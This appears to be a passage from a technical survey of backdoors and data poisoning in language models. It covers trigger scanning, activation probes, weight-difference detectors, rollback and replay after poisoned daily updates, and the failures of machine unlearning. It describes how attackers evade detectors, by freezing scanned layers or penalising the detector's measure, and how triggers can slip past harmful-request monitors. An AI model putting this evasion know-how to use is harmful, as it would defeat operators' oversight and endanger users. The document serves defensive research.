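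The attackers in these tests didn't adapt. Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an adversary could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near-misses. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, the planted trigger was a set of phrases for one US president, and the names of two other presidents worked up to 97% of the time.

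Triggers that consist of a topic or tone are harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to Harry Potter, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the complete scanner, so it is evidence against the method's first step but not necessarily against the whole method.

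### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Their best method inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor.

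The look-up's results are an upper limit on what a real tester would achieve, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every token at the position used in training. Longer triggers would also make the method impractical, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million two-token phrases.

False hits were common in some models. In one backdoored copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the median ordinary token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a copy of Qwen3-4B trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's ranking first was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues say that the look-up works wherever the backdoor is effective. This is true only if "effective" means more effective than ordinary tokens.

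To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how closely the model's refusal mechanism depends on its input and weights together, then divide the value with the candidate token by the value without it. A planted trigger bypasses the mechanism, so this ratio falls. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false hits and retained nearly all the triggers. But their description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, so the test needs repeating with a limit fixed in advance.

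The benchmark also shows how unevenly backdoors take hold. These are the attack success rates for the strongest backdoor of each kind:

| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Calling harmful requests safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
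| Negativity about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Llama 8B was the easiest model to make compliant and the hardest to turn into a bad safety classifier, so neither size nor a general resistance to backdoors explains the pattern. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which combinations of model and behaviour a study includes, since failing to detect a backdoor that works only 5% of the time matters little.

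Hughes and colleagues also tested an attacker who penalises any change in the model's behaviour on clean inputs, to leave fewer traces. The penalty cut the average success rate of backdoors against refusal from about 39% to 9%. Tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models, while the 8-billion-weight model lost roughly half its general ability. The researchers do not report whether their detection methods missed these backdoors.

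### Reading activations

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a fixed weighted sum of these to give each prompt a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier tests in which probes distinguished backdoored models' triggered behaviour from their ordinary behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered case scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from pairs of contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger.

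A probe can detect a backdoor when the trigger appears in use, but not during an audit if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. The probe result also comes from models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, and an adversary who knew about the probe might train a model to evade it. Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests could miss those containing the trigger.

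Knowing where a model recognises the trigger doesn't tell a developer how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, studied models that switch from English to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off other features in the stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer could suppress the switch.

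### Comparing weights

A tester who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version and examine the difference without running either model. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the overall distributions of the weights. Their poisoned models were 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as clean models trained with the same recipe. The comparison requires that recipe, and a dishonest publisher could misreport it.

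Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger itself. For a token k, let x(k) be the numbers that represent it at a given layer of the original model, and let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix there. The raw measure is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

which is large if fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer reacts to that token. On its own this is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures σ in several clean fine-tunes as well and computes

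z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k),

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. As an invented example, a common word with σ = 5.0 has z = 1 if its clean average is 4.8 and its standard deviation 0.2. A trigger word with σ = 1.1 has z = 6 if its clean average is 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.1. The method reports the word with the highest z in any of the early layers it scans.

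Khilar fixed the method's rules before running it on new triggers, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. It had no information about the planted behaviour or whether there was a backdoor. However, the 14 models used only six different triggers, and the largest model in the study had about half a billion weights. A related test, which checks only whether a model has a backdoor, wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After a correction for differences in training settings, it flagged none of them.

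Of these studies, only this one tests its detector thoroughly against attackers who adapt. When the attacker froze some of the scanned layers during the poisoned training, the detector still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker froze all of those layers and then filled them with noise or with another model's changes. It also failed in both cases where the attacker added Khilar's own measure to the training loss as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so reporting several candidates might help, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

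The detection studies compare as follows:

| Study | What the tester knew | Did the attacker adapt? | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The kind of behaviour, at the last step | No | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | The behaviour and the trigger's position | Not in the reported detection tests | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many tokens in some models |
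| Pallakonda and colleagues, cascade | Nothing about the particular command | No | Every copy of one command | 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Khilar | The original model, but not the behaviour | Yes | 14 of 14 models, or none against the best attacks | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |

### Stopping the updates and dating the attack

An operator who finds planted behaviour should first stop training and releasing new versions, but should keep logging, because the logs may show where the poison came from. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures to respond to and resolve such attacks where appropriate, but does not prescribe a sequence of steps.

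The operator then has to find out when the poison entered. If it has a saved copy of the model from each of the last 30 nights, it can run the same test on all of them. A binary search would need only about five tests, but it is reliable only if the behaviour stays visible once it has appeared. The experiments on post-training showed that it may not, because clean updates can deactivate a backdoor that later poison revives.

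The operator should go back to the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on any sample from the suspected source, even if several later copies pass the test. A backdoor may need many poisoned samples before it shows, and in Biswas and colleagues' experiment it hardly spread for twelve rounds.

### Thirty days of daily updates

In an invented case, a service updates its model every night on 10,000 user ratings. Five accounts begin submitting 40 dishonest ratings a day, and the operator discovers this after the thirtieth update. Write w₀ for the model just before the first of those updates, and

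w_t = U(w_{t−1}, D_t, c_t),

where D_t is the data for night t, c_t covers the settings and random choices, and U is the update procedure. Every copy from w₁ to w₃₀ depends on the poisoned data, so the operator has to discard all thirty and return to w₀. It must also discard anything built from them, such as a reward model trained on the ratings or a smaller model trained on their answers.

The operator could avoid this for the running estimate in the section on accumulation. A false observation of 10 on the first night would contribute 0.1 · 0.9²⁹ · 10 ≈ 0.05 to the thirtieth estimate, and the operator could subtract exactly that amount. The operator can't do the same for a neural network, because each gradient depends on the current weights, so the first night's poison changes what the model learns from clean data on every later night.

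The operator removes the dishonest accounts' 1,200 ratings from the 300,000 made on those nights. Some of the remaining 298,800 are honest ratings of answers that showed the planted behaviour. If there are 3,000 of these, removing them too leaves 295,800 ratings to replay, in their original order, from w₀.

Whether the replay works well depends on the training method. DPO and KTO can learn from answers that another model wrote. Cursor's method requires answers from the model it is updating, and the replayed model differs from the one that wrote the logged answers. The operator can correct for this by multiplying each answer's influence by

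p_replayed(y | x) / p_logged(y | x),

the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to answer y for prompt x. The ratio can become extreme for long answers. If the replayed model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 1% higher, the ratio is 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3. Beyond a certain point, collecting fresh ratings is better.

To carry out this replay, the operator needs to have kept:

- the weights of w₀, together with the optimiser's internal state, which determines the size of the next steps;
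- every prompt, answer and rating, with its time and the account it came from;
- the version of the model that wrote each answer, and the probability it gave that answer;
- the code, filters, settings and random seeds for each update;
- a list of everything built from each version.

Saving the model every night takes a manageable amount of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, a copy with its optimiser state typically takes about 112 gigabytes, so thirty copies take about 3.4 terabytes. Operators are more likely to have problems because they delete copies too soon. An operator who kept only the last 14 would have no clean copy in this example and would have to return to an older release, if there was one.

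### What each repair costs

| Repair | Cost | Evidence that the poison is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to an earlier copy | About a day in the case of GPT-4o, and everything learned since | Strong if records show that the copy is older than the poison |
| Returning and replaying clean updates | All the updates since that copy, 30 in the example | Strong if the operator has identified all the poison |
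| Full retraining without the poison | The whole of training | Strong on the same condition |
| Retraining the affected shards | The affected share of training, plus running every shard's model for each answer | Strong on the same condition |
| Further fine-tuning on clean data | Usually a small part of training | Test results only, and the backdoor may be merely inactive |
| Approximate unlearning | Up to 10% of training in the main experiments | Test results only, and often poor |

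How much retraining sharding avoids depends on how the developer divides the data. If it had assigned the 1,200 dishonest ratings to 20 shards at random, every shard would almost certainly have contained some, and the developer would have had to retrain all 20. Keeping each account's ratings in one shard would have confined the dishonest ratings, which came from five accounts, to at most five shards.

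The condition in the middle rows is hard to meet. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that full retraining fails when the developer has identified only part of the poison, because the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. In the example, finding 80% of the dishonest ratings would leave 240, more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning.

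Removing data can activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an adversary who submits poisoned samples along with others that cancel their effect, and later asks the developer to delete the cancelling samples. A developer who honours deletion requests should therefore test the model after each substantial removal.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to produce the model that retraining would have given, with much less computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training computation. None of the eight matched retraining across the attacks.

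Success in one test did not reliably predict success in another. One attack lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining without the poison raised it to 89.2%, and continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 87.7%. But continued training typically failed to remove attacks on particular images. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned samples, left the damaged classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

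Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples move the weights further than ordinary samples do, and in directions that clean data barely affects, which fits Zhan and colleagues' account of durable backdoors. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked both ideas only on simple linear models.

Later results are still mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success in removing planted behaviour from an image classifier varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, even when the developer had identified all the poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway.

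Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, which are components of each layer, cut compliance with triggered harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three quarters of its score on a general-knowledge test. Removing 90% of the network raised the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general-knowledge score fell to chance.

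Precise repair may be possible once the tester knows the trigger. Khilar reports that a small edit to the weights, built from the recovered token, removed the backdoor, while every alternative tried failed. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values, for example, left the attack success rate at 97%, so the weights where a trigger is easiest to detect may be the wrong ones to repair.

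### Testing the repaired model

The operator should test the repaired model on triggered inputs and compare it with a model trained without the poisoned data. If the repaired model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 passed tests, the rate could still be about 1%, and an agent that encounters the trigger 1,000 times a day could misbehave about ten times a day. The operator also needs tests for other triggers, since an adversary who planted one backdoor may have planted more.

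Ordinary checks on unlearning can be misleading too. They usually ask whether the model still fits the deleted samples unusually well, and most of the eight methods did well on that test. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one. Before training, they add a small random pattern ξ to some inputs and keep a record of it. After the removal they compute

I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input and ε is the strength of the pattern. If the model retains no trace of the pattern, I averages zero. After unlearning, it often stayed above zero. An operator could mark some of its own harmless samples in this way and remove them along with the poison, to see whether the method erases anything completely. The marks would have to be in the data before the attack, and erasing them would not prove that a backdoor had gone.
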